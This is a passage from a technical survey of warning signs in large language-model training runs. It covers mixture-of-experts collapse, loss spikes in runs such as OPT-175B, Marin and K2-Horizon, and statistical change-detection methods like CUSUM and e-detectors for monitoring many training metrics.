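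The growth persisted, occurred in particular experts and stopped after an intervention aimed at its source, so it was a real structural change. The evidence that it harmed the model is weaker, because the loss was no worse without clipping. StepFun was concerned about numerical overflow and later instability. Rapid growth distinguished the faulty experts. An alarm based on activation size alone could be misleading, because special tokens and punctuation also produced large activations in earlier layers, but those were stable.

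### Experts that shrink while the loss falls

StepFun found that an expert's activations can vanish, and its weights can shrink or stop growing, even while the router keeps sending it tokens. StepFun recommends watching for a falling min-to-median ratio as an early warning.

That ratio can miss a failure that affects a whole layer, because the median falls too. Jin and colleagues saw this in models with 60 and 180 billion parameters, where each token used eight of the 768 routed experts in a layer. In the lower layers, the norms of the experts' weights grew at first, then fell to less than a tenth of their initial values. The first mixture-of-experts layer was the worst affected. The shared expert, which processes every token, kept a normal weight norm. Training and validation loss continued to fall, and the load statistics showed no distinctive sign of the failure.

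Jin and colleagues then masked all the routed experts in an affected layer, removing their contribution from the model, and found almost no loss of quality. In the 60-billion-parameter model, a layer's routed experts hold nearly 2 billion parameters, so the failure wasted a lot of capacity. Masking is stronger evidence than the norms because it directly tests whether the rest of the model depends on the experts.

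One cause was ε, a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that AdamW adds to the divisor when it rescales gradients, to prevent division by zero. For a steady gradient g, the update is proportional to

g / (|g| + ε)

For a steady gradient of size g, Adam's update is proportional to g/(g + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁸, this ratio is 0.99 when g is 10⁻⁶ but only 0.01 when g is 10⁻¹⁰. ε does not affect weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights while learning has almost stopped. The lower-layer experts had gradients small enough for this to matter.

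Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² restores the update for a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.99, and in practice it largely prevented the shrinkage. Muon also largely prevented it, because the effect of its ε depends on the norm of a whole matrix instead of the size of each entry. But benchmark performance did not improve accordingly. Experts with healthy norms are not necessarily useful, so normal norms can't rule out wasted capacity.

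Jin and colleagues suspected that the upper layers were learning to work without the lower layers early in training. This can happen within the first few thousand steps, after which the lower layers receive little gradient and have difficulty recovering. To prevent this, the team temporarily added a second prediction loss, called LM Loss as Auxiliary Loss (LLAL). It measures how well the output of an early mixture-of-experts layer predicts the next token when passed through the model's final matrix. The upper layers can't reduce this loss, so the early layer has to learn something useful itself.

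The team used LLAL on a 180-billion-parameter model for only 4,000 of 135,000 steps. This prevented the collapse and improved validation loss and load balance. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on MMLU and by 4.8 points on the harder MMLU-Pro. The lasting effect of such a brief intervention supports the idea of a critical early period. However, direct training of an early layer might help even a model with healthy experts, so the gains may not come entirely from preventing the collapse.

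Jin and colleagues also found collapsed layers in released models, including MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, so a model can evidently be capable despite them. To catch such a collapse, an engineer could compare expert norms across layers and mask one layer's experts at occasional checkpoints. Masking needs only an extra evaluation, which takes far less compute than a second training run.

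### Uneven load before a plateau

Load statistics are more useful when balancing fails. In the first few runs of Trinity Large, described by Sirovatka and colleagues, the loss fell normally and the load looked roughly balanced at first. Then the routing drifted, MaxVio suddenly climbed, and some experts collapsed. The loss and evaluation scores plateaued at the same time, so MaxVio helped identify the problem but gave no clear advance warning.

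Lowering the learning rate helped only for a while, as did two changes to the normalization layers. The team then made six changes at once, including a new balancing method, more dense layers before the first experts and higher numerical precision. The collapse did not return. A bug had disabled one of the six, the z-loss, so the other five probably kept the collapse from returning, but the team had no time to test them separately.

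The usual bias update moves every bias by the same fixed amount, whether an expert is 50% or 0.1% below the average load, so the biases keep oscillating around their best values. The new balancing method makes smaller corrections for smaller errors and averages them over time. In preliminary tests, a version that didn't limit the size of the corrections lowered MaxVio quickly but became unstable later, so a low MaxVio early in training is not a reliable sign of stability.

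*No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of 801-30B-A3B, a 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, on 11.8 trillion tokens. It includes a case where there may have been early warning of a failure. In a pilot run, layers 15 and 18 became severely unbalanced, but the aggregate MaxVio stayed in its usual range and did not reveal the problem.

The team revised several settings before the main run, and the imbalance appeared later than in the pilot. At 3 trillion tokens, layer 15 had a MaxVio of about 5, compared with more than 14 in the pilot. But the layer's MaxVio still rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, while the global value stayed fairly stable. Benchmark gains slowed over the same interval and scores then largely flattened, so the rise began nearly 4 trillion tokens before the plateau.

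*No Second Run* calls this only a possible association, and its fine-tuning tests weaken the link further. The team briefly fine-tuned checkpoints on worked problems and instructions, then tested them on different benchmarks. From 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens, the average score without fine-tuning stayed near 61, but the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. The model was apparently still learning, so the imbalance may have preceded a plateau in the benchmark scores rather than in the model's abilities. However, the rise is small, and the team did not repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds.

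Very even load can also be a problem. In an earlier pilot, a strong balancing penalty pushed MaxVio low in every layer, and the team worried that it was preventing the experts from specializing. Reflection has more direct evidence from Beam, whose busiest expert had only 1.04 times the average load at the end of pretraining, averaged over layers. During mid-training, which used more code and science, Reflection found that enforcing balance in the same way could hinder specialization and lower performance. It turned off the balancing penalty and stopped updating the biases, then monitored expert loads, the probabilities of the chosen experts, router entropy and the rank of the router's weights. After such a change, a moderate rise in MaxVio could simply reflect the new data, so an alarm threshold from pretraining would no longer be appropriate.

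## What do the public logs of large runs show about warning signs?

Few teams publish statistics as detailed as the per-layer loads of 801-30B-A3B. The earliest public records of large runs were mainly diaries. Engineers at Meta kept notes around the clock while they trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, and *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* puts the released logbook at 114 pages. Notes like these show what people noticed and tried before anyone knew the cause of a problem. By contrast, BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) is a metrics dashboard, which the collaboration updated in public from the first day of training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model.

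Marin's engineers published dashboards and a retrospective of their 32-billion-parameter run. A retrospective is easier to follow than a logbook, but its writers already know how the run ended. The K2 team released the logs of 58 runs with *K2-Horizon*. It also analyzed the erased branches, the stretches of training it discarded when it went back to an earlier checkpoint. Most records skip such branches or mention them only briefly. They also rarely include statistics for single layers or for the optimizer's running averages.

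### Loss scale and activation norms in OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B in FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds anything smaller than about 0.00000003 to zero. Many gradients are that small, so the job multiplied the loss by a large factor, the loss scale, before the backward pass and divided the gradients by it afterwards. When a scaled gradient overflows, meaning it is too large for FP16, the software automatically skips the update and lowers the loss scale. After many steps without an overflow, it raises the scale again. Typical settings halve the scale at each overflow and double it after 2,000 consecutive steps without one. With these settings, 16 overflows reduce the scale from 65,536 to 1, and it takes 32,000 steps without an overflow to return to 65,536.

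Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) noticed in *OPT* that when the loss diverged, the loss scale tended to crash to zero and the norm of the final layer's activations tended to spike. They lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, choosing one where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activation norm would fall rather than grow without limit. They could confirm the second condition only after restarting, so the activation norm was partly a test of whether the fix had worked.

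Zhang and colleagues give no lead time for either signal. A falling loss scale is unlikely to give much advance warning, because it falls only after gradients have overflowed. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), which studies models that match images with captions, describes a case where the overflows coincided with the loss spike. BF16 covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers and normally needs no loss scale, so runs that use it usually don't have this signal.

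OPT-175B's curves also contain many interruptions unrelated to the model. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones.

### Spikes in BLOOM and GLM-130B

ML Engineering's *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a guide co-written by the BLOOM engineer Stas Bekman, sorts loss spikes by whether training recovers quickly, slowly or never fully. BigScience's trial model with 104 billion parameters kept diverging early, but BLOOM had a single spike and recovered in 200 steps. Between the two runs, the team switched from FP16 to BF16, cleaned the data and added normalization after the embedding, so readers can't tell from the logs which change mattered most.

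The guide attributes most spikes to pockets of bad data, but says the batch just before a spike usually looks ordinary because the trouble often starts many steps earlier. That would leave time for a warning, but the claim is a judgment based on many loss curves, and the guide does not identify a stream that moved first. For another model, IDEFICS-80B, engineers plotted the loss on two datasets separately. Some spikes appeared in both curves and others in only one, so a spike in the total loss does not have to involve every kind of text.

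*GLM-130B* (2022) reports a more specific sign from a 130-billion-parameter model, also trained in FP16. Training usually collapsed a few steps after a spike in the gradient norm, and the embedding layer usually caused the spike. Multiplying that layer's gradient by 0.1 removed most spikes. The final run had only three loss divergences, all late, and shrinking the embedding gradient even more helped with those too.

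This success is a little surprising, because AdamW's division cancels any constant factor in a gradient, and Takase and colleagues found that shrinking embedding gradients did not prevent spikes in their models. Clipping may explain the difference. If the embedding's gradient has norm 10 and the other layers' gradients have a combined norm of 0.5, clipping the total norm to 1 shrinks every layer's gradient about tenfold. If the embedding's gradient is first scaled down to norm 1, the total norm is 1.12, and clipping shrinks the other layers' gradients by only about 11%.

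### How Marin's engineers acted on the warnings

For about 70,000 steps, the loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model spiked often but recovered quickly. Marin's engineers thought the run was probably fine, partly because the model was doing better than their other test models for the same amount of compute. Some outside experts agreed, since the spikes didn't seem to change the overall trajectory, but others told the engineers the run was doomed.

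The spikes typically followed steps with a large gradient norm. Because the norm was usually near 0.2 and the clipping threshold was 1, a gradient four times the usual size passed through unchanged. At about step 56,400, the engineers lowered the threshold to 0.2, but the spikes continued.

They then turned to the update norm. According to Marin's retrospective, spikes in the update norm always came before spikes in the gradient norm. From about step 72,200, a filter tracked the mean and standard deviation of the last 128 update norms and clipped any update more than two standard deviations above the mean. The engineers also adopted a rule from OLMo that skips such updates altogether. These measures softened the spikes without ending them. (The engineers accidentally left the clipping filter off for a few thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the later trouble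 worse.)

An update can become too large while the gradient norm still looks normal. In AdamW's update, the running average of gradients usually has a decay rate of 0.9, and the running average of their squares has a slower one, β₂. Suppose one group of parameters has had almost no gradient for a long time and then starts to receive a steady one. After k steps, its update is

(1 − 0.9^k)/√(1 − β₂^k)

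times the size at which it will eventually settle. With β₂ = 0.999, this factor is 6.5 after 10 steps. The group may still contribute very little to the total gradient norm. But its oversized update can move the weights to a worse place, where the next gradients and the loss are both larger. With β₂ = 0.95, the factor never exceeds 1.1.

The best count of such warnings comes from *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*. It measures how far the running average v of squared gradients has fallen behind the current gradients g:

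RMS = √mean(g²/v)

The RMS is about 1 when v is up to date. In the layer that converts image patches into vectors, an RMS of 2.3 or more came 1 to 8 steps before 28 of 30 loss spikes, although the separate counts for the two models (14 of 15 and 13 of 15) add up to 27. Lowering β₂ removed the spikes, which supports the explanation that an out-of-date v causes them.

The same measurement would still raise many false alarms. The larger model had 76 RMS spikes but only 15 loss spikes, so about four out of five alarms would have been false. The result also depended on the layer, and in one from the middle of the network, no loss spike followed an RMS spike. A single update norm for the whole model could miss a problem in one layer.

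Marin's engineers report that a spike in the update norm preceded every loss spike, but they don't report how many update spikes occurred without a loss spike following. If update norms in healthy training were normally distributed, an alarm set at two standard deviations above the mean would go off on 2.3% of healthy steps, or about 1,600 times in 70,000 steps.

### The spike that did not recover

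Near step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not return to its old level. The spike was small, so its height did not distinguish it from the earlier ones. Marin's engineers tried skipping the step that had caused it. They also restarted with a rebuilt optimizer state, including a history of update norms for the filter. This run was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. Switching to the Muon optimizer delayed the problem slightly, but then the loss began to climb steadily.

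The engineers finally kept the weights from step 80,000, added QK-Norm, which limits the size of attention logits, and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first but recovered in about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to an earlier account. At 33.6 million tokens per step, that is about 300 or 190 steps. The learning rate was still below a third of its peak at that point, and a low learning rate temporarily lowers the loss. The earlier account says the warm-up made the loss overshoot before it settled slightly below its old level.

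The next 80,000 steps had no loss spikes, which is more important than the speed of the recovery. The engineers concluded that the instability came from attention, not the optimizer's state. This is plausible, since the other restarts failed, but the engineers' accounts don't include attention logits from before the change. QK-Norm is not always necessary at this size or above, since a trial run with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it.

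### Counting spikes in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* uses a fixed definition of a spike, which the K2 team had introduced in *K2-V2*. At step t, let m(t) be the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. The typical deviation is the median absolute deviation over the same window:

MAD(t) = median of |y(s) − m(s)|

where y(s) is the loss at step s. The robust z-score is then

z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826·MAD(t))

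The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. The harmless jump in the largest model's loss from 0.89 to 1.07 has a z-score of about 15. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps.

Medians make the score robust because one huge value hardly changes them. Marin's filter used a mean and a standard deviation, which are more sensitive. Suppose 127 update norms are near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one is 5. The large value raises the filter's threshold from 1.10 to 1.74 until it leaves the window, so the filter stops clipping updates with norms between those two thresholds.

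The K2 team counted episodes on the accepted trajectory (the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model) separately from those on erased branches. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back, while a rollback goes back further. The 375-billion-parameter model has two rows because its data and optimizer state changed partway through training.

| Run | Episodes, accepted | Episodes, erased | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
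|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

Counting the branches erased by rollbacks, the largest model had 267 spike episodes in its first phase and 109 in its second. The accepted trajectory alone contains 83 and 71, which makes the two phases look about equally stable. Of the model's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike episode. The longest went back 4,217 steps and discarded about 141 billion tokens of training.

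Most of the spikes were short. In phase 1, half of the accepted episodes lasted four steps or fewer, although the median peak had a z-score of about 17 and the largest about 950. One excursion, which began at step 84,114, lasted much longer. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back about 2,500 steps, to step 82,001, and the run then passed the same point without an excursion.

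### A spike that kept coming back

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss of the 375-billion-parameter model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the job resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Of ten attempts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past this point, but the loss then spiked near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The job resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch.

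If the replays read the same batches in the same order, bad data alone can't explain this, because the later replay got past those batches with different weights. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) finds the same dependence on weights in experiments. When models with different starting weights read the data in the same order, their ordinary loss fluctuations match, but their spikes can occur at different steps.

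This also explains why skipping data often fails to stop spikes. According to *COPUS* (2026), engineers training PaLM saw roughly 20 spikes and recovered by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batches that had triggered them. But when Chen and colleagues skipped such batches in a small model, later spikes still occurred. Adding learned scales to the normalization layers worked better, substantially reducing spikes in five pairs of runs with matched seeds. Similarly, in BLOOM's trial runs, changing the random seed usually just moved the problem elsewhere.

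The repeated replays also complicate the spike counts, because each attempt at the same stretch can add another episode to the erased total. If half of the forty-odd resumes from step 200,500 ended in a spike, those spikes would make up more than a tenth of phase 1's 184 erased episodes.

### Does the gradient norm give enough notice?

The K2 team tested whether the gradient norm gave warning of spikes in the 375-billion-parameter run. It modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step from the gradient norms of the preceding steps. Spikes cluster, so a high gradient norm left over from one spike could look like a prediction of the next. To account for this, the team also included the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

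Gradient norms gave a clear warning only in the last ten steps before a spike. The odds of a spike grew 1.9-fold in phase 1 and 1.8-fold in phase 2 for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the gradient norm. Gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction.

These odds are too small for a useful alarm. With 83 episodes in 210,000 accepted steps, an episode begins on about 1 in 2,500 steps. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal multiplies the odds by 1.9² = 3.6, which raises the chance to about 1 in 700. Clipping would also be a poor alarm, because the gradient norm exceeded the clipping threshold on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1, or more than 3,000 times. *SPAM* (2025) also finds gradient spikes in every type of layer in smaller models, even with cleaner data.

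Marin's observations are compatible with this result, because its engineers report the order of events but not how many steps separated them, and because the K2 team tested the gradient norm but not the update norm. The lead was at most eight steps in the image-and-text models and a few steps in GLM-130B. None of these records shows that a gradient or update norm gives reliable warning hundreds of steps ahead.

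A signal this close to a spike may be the start of the spike itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this kind of instability with a ball bouncing between the walls of a steep valley. In a valley with curvature c, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate γ multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − γc. When γc is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. At γc = 2.5, the gradient grows 1.5-fold per step and the excess loss grows 2.25-fold.

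Suppose c is 100 and the gradient norm is normally 0.2. When the gradient across the valley also reaches 0.2, the total norm has risen by 41%, but the excess loss is only 0.0002. Seven steps later, the excess loss is about 0.06, five times the usual fluctuation in the K2 run, and the detector flags a spike. The gradient norm rose noticeably before the loss did, but the same growing oscillation caused both increases. Researchers don't yet know whether spikes in large runs develop this way.

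Even a few steps of warning could be enough for an automatic filter, which can act within a single step. Marin's filters acted that quickly but didn't remove the cause. A person would be far too slow, as would K2-Horizon's monitor, which checks the loss every 30 minutes.

In the replays near step 199,540, five out of six attempts spiked about 40 steps after the same checkpoint. This suggests that the saved state and the upcoming batches together already made a spike likely by then. The gradient norm can't reflect a batch that the job has not read yet. Other statistics of the saved state might have revealed the weakness, but the published analysis covers only the loss and the gradient norm.

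### Why K2-V2's spikes came earlier

In *K2-V2*'s 70-billion-parameter run, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. Spikes were spread much more evenly in the K2-Horizon models above 0.9 billion parameters, with 43% to 67% occurring in that period. The K2 team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference. K2-V2's learning rate decreased along a cosine curve, while these K2-Horizon models kept their peak rate until the end of pretraining. The 0.9-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model also had a cosine schedule, and 91% of its spikes occurred in the first 40% of training.

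The comparison is suggestive, but the 0.9-billion-parameter model also had a different tokenizer and a shorter run. The evidence from mid-training is mixed. As the learning rate of the 375-billion-parameter model fell to a tenth of its peak, its spikes became milder, with only two above a z-score of 10. The accepted trajectory still had 12 episodes in 57,000 steps, or one every 4,750, compared with one every 3,400 in phase 2. GLM-130B's spikes became more frequent even as its learning rate fell, although FP16 may have caused this.

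The timing of the spikes affects how an engineer should set an alarm. A threshold that becomes less sensitive after the first 40% of training might have suited K2-V2, but it would have missed about half of the spikes in phase 1 of the largest K2-Horizon model. Fixed loss thresholds can also stop being useful during a run. K2-Horizon's monitor signaled a rollback when ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. The average loss was above 0.97 throughout phase 2, so without new thresholds, the first condition would have ruled out very little.

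### Missing baselines and internal statistics

Marin's engineers added much of their instrumentation because the run was already spiking, so there is less data on how the same metrics behaved beforehand. Their filters, which skipped or clipped some updates, then changed what was logged. A skipped update appears in the log with a norm of zero, and a clipped update appears at its reduced size. Any search for warning signs in the later part of the run therefore has to rely on data that reflect both the model and the filters.

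Rollbacks also hide how spikes would have ended. When the K2 team stopped the wide spike at step 84,547, the loss was still above normal, and nobody can know whether it would have recovered. *K2-V2* notes that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tasks, which is a good reason to stop them. But the worst spikes then end up on discarded branches, partly because monitoring is used to decide what to roll back. Studying only the accepted trajectory would therefore make spikes seem more harmless than they are.

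*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) includes internal statistics from the training of a 546-billion-parameter model, which are rare for a run this large. It shows the distribution of updates to individual parameters at three points late in training. Most layers looked normal, but in the embedding and some other layers the updates fell into several separate groups. As in the image-and-text models, a total over all layers could have hidden this.

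The optimizer's average of squared gradients might give earlier warning of a loss spike. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports seven spikes in a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each one, this average shrank by about 0.1% per step in the embedding and in the attention value matrices, which is the rate with β₂ = 0.999 when new gradients add almost nothing to it. After 1,000 steps at that rate, the average has fallen by 63%, and the same gradient produces an update 1.6 times as large. Lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes in a model with 187 million parameters.

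Logging the norm of this average for each layer would take little computation because AdamW already keeps the average in memory. However, the lead time might be shorter in the largest runs. K2-Horizon used β₂ = 0.95, so the average mostly reflects gradients from about the last 20 steps instead of the last 1,000, and its slow decay might give only a few dozen steps of warning before the spike.

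## How can real changes be detected across thousands of noisy signals?

Most of the alarms in these public records were based on a single stream, usually the loss. An engineer who wants to catch faults in single layers or experts has to monitor thousands of streams, and with that many, false alarms will occur regularly by chance.

### How false alarms add up

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* trained for 450,000 steps. Suppose a stream from such a run is pure noise, with one independent reading per step from a normal distribution, and an alarm goes off whenever a reading is more than five standard deviations above the mean. Each reading has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of setting off the alarm, so the stream would average 0.13 false alarms over the whole run. Five thousand such streams would produce 2.25 billion readings and about 645 false alarms, or one about every 700 steps. A real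 run could easily have more streams than this, since Beam's expert loads alone could fill 13,312.

Raising the threshold to 6.1 standard deviations brings the expected number of false alarms back to about one. Large spikes would still cross it, but small lasting changes rarely would. If a layer's average activation norm rose by half a standard deviation and stayed there, its readings would cross the new threshold about once in 100 million steps, compared with about once in 290,000 for the old one.

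*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces fixed thresholds to Shewhart's work on industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. A fixed threshold uses only the latest reading, so it can miss a small shift when the evidence is spread over many readings.

### How CUSUM accumulates evidence

Page's cumulative sum method (CUSUM), from 1954, adds up this evidence. For each reading x, it computes the logarithm of how much more probable x would be after the change than before it. For normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift of size δ, this is δx − δ²/2. The running total is

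W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + δx − δ²/2)

and an alarm goes off when W exceeds a threshold b. With δ = 0.5, four readings might give:

| Reading x | 0.5x − 0.125 | W |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.650 |
| 1.1 | 0.425 | 1.075 |

Before a change, the total drifts down by 0.125 per step on average and keeps returning to zero. Without the floor at zero, a long healthy stretch would build up a large negative total, which would delay detection of a later change. After the change, the total drifts up by 0.125 per step on average.

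With a threshold of b, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^b readings. For one false alarm per 2.25 billion readings, b is ln(2,250,000,000) = 21.5, so after a change the total takes about 21.5/0.125 = 172 steps to reach the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 50 steps. According to Halme and Koivunen, no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay if the readings are independent and both distributions are known.

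Because b is a logarithm, watching more streams adds little delay. With one false alarm per 450,000 steps, the delay for a single stream would be 104 steps, and allowing for the other 4,999 streams adds only 68 steps.

The engineer has to choose δ, the shift size the CUSUM is designed to detect, in advance. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 has no upward drift if the actual shift is 0.25, so detection may take an extremely long time. The CUSUM also needs a second total, with the sign of x reversed, to detect a decrease.

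### Bayesian detection with run lengths

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid choosing δ by tracking a probability for every possible date of the last change. The run length r is the number of readings since that change. Each new reading either extends the run by one or ends it, and the hazard H is the prior probability that it ends. If π(r) is the probability density that a run of length r assigns to the new reading, the update is

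P(r + 1) ∝ P(r)·π(r)·(1 − H)

P(0) ∝ Σ P(r)·π(r)·H

followed by dividing everything by the total. Each candidate run estimates its mean and variance only from readings since its own start.

Suppose H is 1/1,000, and there is a 99.9% probability that a long run of readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is continuing. There is then a 0.1% probability that a new run has started, with an unknown mean whose prior standard deviation is 3. If the next reading is 4, the probability of the new run rises to 30%. A second reading of 4 would raise it to 99.9%, while a second reading of 0 would lower it to 1%. The method therefore handles an isolated outlier fairly well without a separate rule.

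With a constant hazard, P(0) equals H whatever the data, because the two update formulas contain the same sum. An alarm therefore has to use the total probability of short runs, such as those under 200 steps.

The hazard also has to be chosen with the number of streams in mind, because a value of 1/1,000 across 5,000 streams means expecting five changes at every step. Adams and MacKay's method also takes more computation than CUSUM, which stores one number per stream. It drops run lengths with negligible probability, but the average work per reading is still proportional to the expected run length. With runs of 10,000 steps, 5,000 streams would need about 50 million updates per training step.

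### Combining evidence from many streams

If a fault affects many layers at once, an engineer can detect it sooner by pooling their readings. The simplest way is to add up the readings from all 5,000 streams at each step, scale the total to a standard deviation of 1, and run a single CUSUM on it. Suppose every affected stream shifts up by half a standard deviation, the noise is independent, and the engineer accepts one false alarm per 450,000 steps.

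| Streams that shift | Shift in the scaled total | Approximate delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 520,000 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 35 | 1 |

When 100 of 5,000 streams change, pooling them works far better than running a separate CUSUM on each, but pooling is useless when only one stream changes, because the noise from the other 4,999 hides the change.

Several methods try to do well in both cases. One adds up the streams' separate CUSUM totals, which also works if the streams change at different times. If at most L streams can change, *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) describes a refinement that adds only the L largest. Xie and Siegmund's method, from *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012), assumes that each stream changes with probability p. If ℓ is the log-likelihood evidence from one stream since a candidate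 start date, the method adds up

ln(1 − p + p·e^ℓ)

over all streams and then picks the start date with the largest sum. With p = 0.1, evidence of 1 shrinks to 0.16, while evidence of 10 shrinks only to 7.7. Weak evidence, which is mostly noise, therefore contributes little.

A newer method, ocd, discards weak evidence entirely. It uses several cut-offs in parallel so that it can adapt to few or many changed streams. Chan's method also gives less weight to weak evidence. *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (2020) compares ocd with three older methods in simulations. The table shows average detection delays for 2,000 streams when the squared shifts add up to 1.

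| Streams that change | Sum of CUSUMs | Xie and Siegmund | Chan | ocd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317 | 80 | 60 | 67 |
| 44 | 596 | 149 | 145 | 136 |
| 2,000 | 2,127 | 1,020 | 2,075 | 361 |

Ocd is the safest choice when it's unclear how widespread a fault will be. But rankings from simulations may not carry over to a long training run. Halme and Koivunen, for example, compared methods at about one false alarm per 1,000 steps, which would mean about 450 false alarms over 450,000 steps.

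### E-detectors need fewer assumptions

CUSUM's threshold relies on knowing how healthy readings are distributed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, need only a factor L(t) that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1, given everything logged so far, while nothing has changed. One version of their detector starts at 0 and updates

M(t) = L(t)·(M(t − 1) + 1)

This is like betting one new dollar at every step that a change begins there, at odds that favour the gambler only if a change has happened. After t healthy steps, the gambler has bet t dollars and holds at most t dollars on average. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 2.25 billion, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 2.25 billion steps.

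Router entropy divided by its maximum always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it a convenient example. If its expected value in a healthy layer is at least 0.9, an engineer could use

L = 1 + 5(0.9 − x)

When the entropy x falls to 0.7 and stays there, L is 2, and M passes 2.25 billion after 31 steps. This calculation requires the expected next reading to be at least 0.9 whatever the earlier readings were, but it doesn't require the readings to be normally distributed or independent. A stream that sometimes dips to 0.85 and stays there for a while would violate the 0.9 requirement, so the engineer would have to set the limit below such ordinary dips.

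Shin and colleagues tested their approach on a basketball team's winning and losing margins, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season. The same framework can handle heavy-tailed data, or data in which an adversary has corrupted a small fraction of the readings.

### Which of the reported streams really changed?

After an alarm, an engineer also wants to know which streams to inspect. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported streams that have not changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that if the average wait for a false alarm is finite, no method can guarantee a rate below 100%. Even if no stream ever changes, the method will eventually report some, and all of them will be false discoveries.

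They instead allow the error to grow in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For K streams, a run of at most T steps and a target rate q, their method sets α = q/T and ranks the e-detectors from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least

K/(αr)

and reports the top r streams. For 5,000 streams, 450,000 steps and a target of 5%, this threshold is 45 billion divided by r. One stream alone has to reach 45 billion, but 100 streams need only 450 million each. For lasting shifts of half a standard deviation, that corresponds to about 196 and 159 steps. The false discovery rate then stays at or below 5% whenever the engineer decides to stop and read the report.

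The streams may depend on each other, as long as each detector's condition holds given the readings of all of them. In simulations with 100 streams, the method found more of the real changes than a CUSUM method adjusted for the length of monitoring, and found them sooner. The guarantee covers only the streams on the current list, so it would not apply to a dashboard that keeps every past alarm on display.

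### What goes wrong with training data

The calculations so far mostly assume a stable baseline and independent normal noise, and training logs have neither. In the second phase of the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss fell by 0.03 over 190,000 steps, about 2.5 times its usual fluctuation. A CUSUM for downward shifts with a fixed baseline would raise an alarm after roughly 20,000 steps of this ordinary progress. Subtracting the expected trend, taken from a trailing median or a smaller reference run, and monitoring the remainder avoids this. However, a trailing median eventually absorbs real changes too. With a 4,500-step window, it moves to a new level after about 2,250 steps, which is too soon to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, since that would take 4,300 steps. For gradual faults, such as slowly shrinking experts, *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel,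 2015) describes a method that looks for a change of slope in some of the streams.

Autocorrelation, meaning that each reading resembles the one before, does more damage. Weight norms are an obvious case, since one update barely changes them. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is ρ and fades geometrically, the variance of a long average is larger by a factor of

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

or 19 when ρ = 0.9. An average over 1,000 steps is then only as precise as one over 53 independent readings. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM that should have raised one false alarm per 2.25 billion readings would raise one every few hundred. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous reading from each reading removes the correlation, but it also removes most of a lasting shift. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation then takes about 3,300 steps, 19 times as long as before. This is the true cost of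 the noise, which the 172-step figure had ignored.

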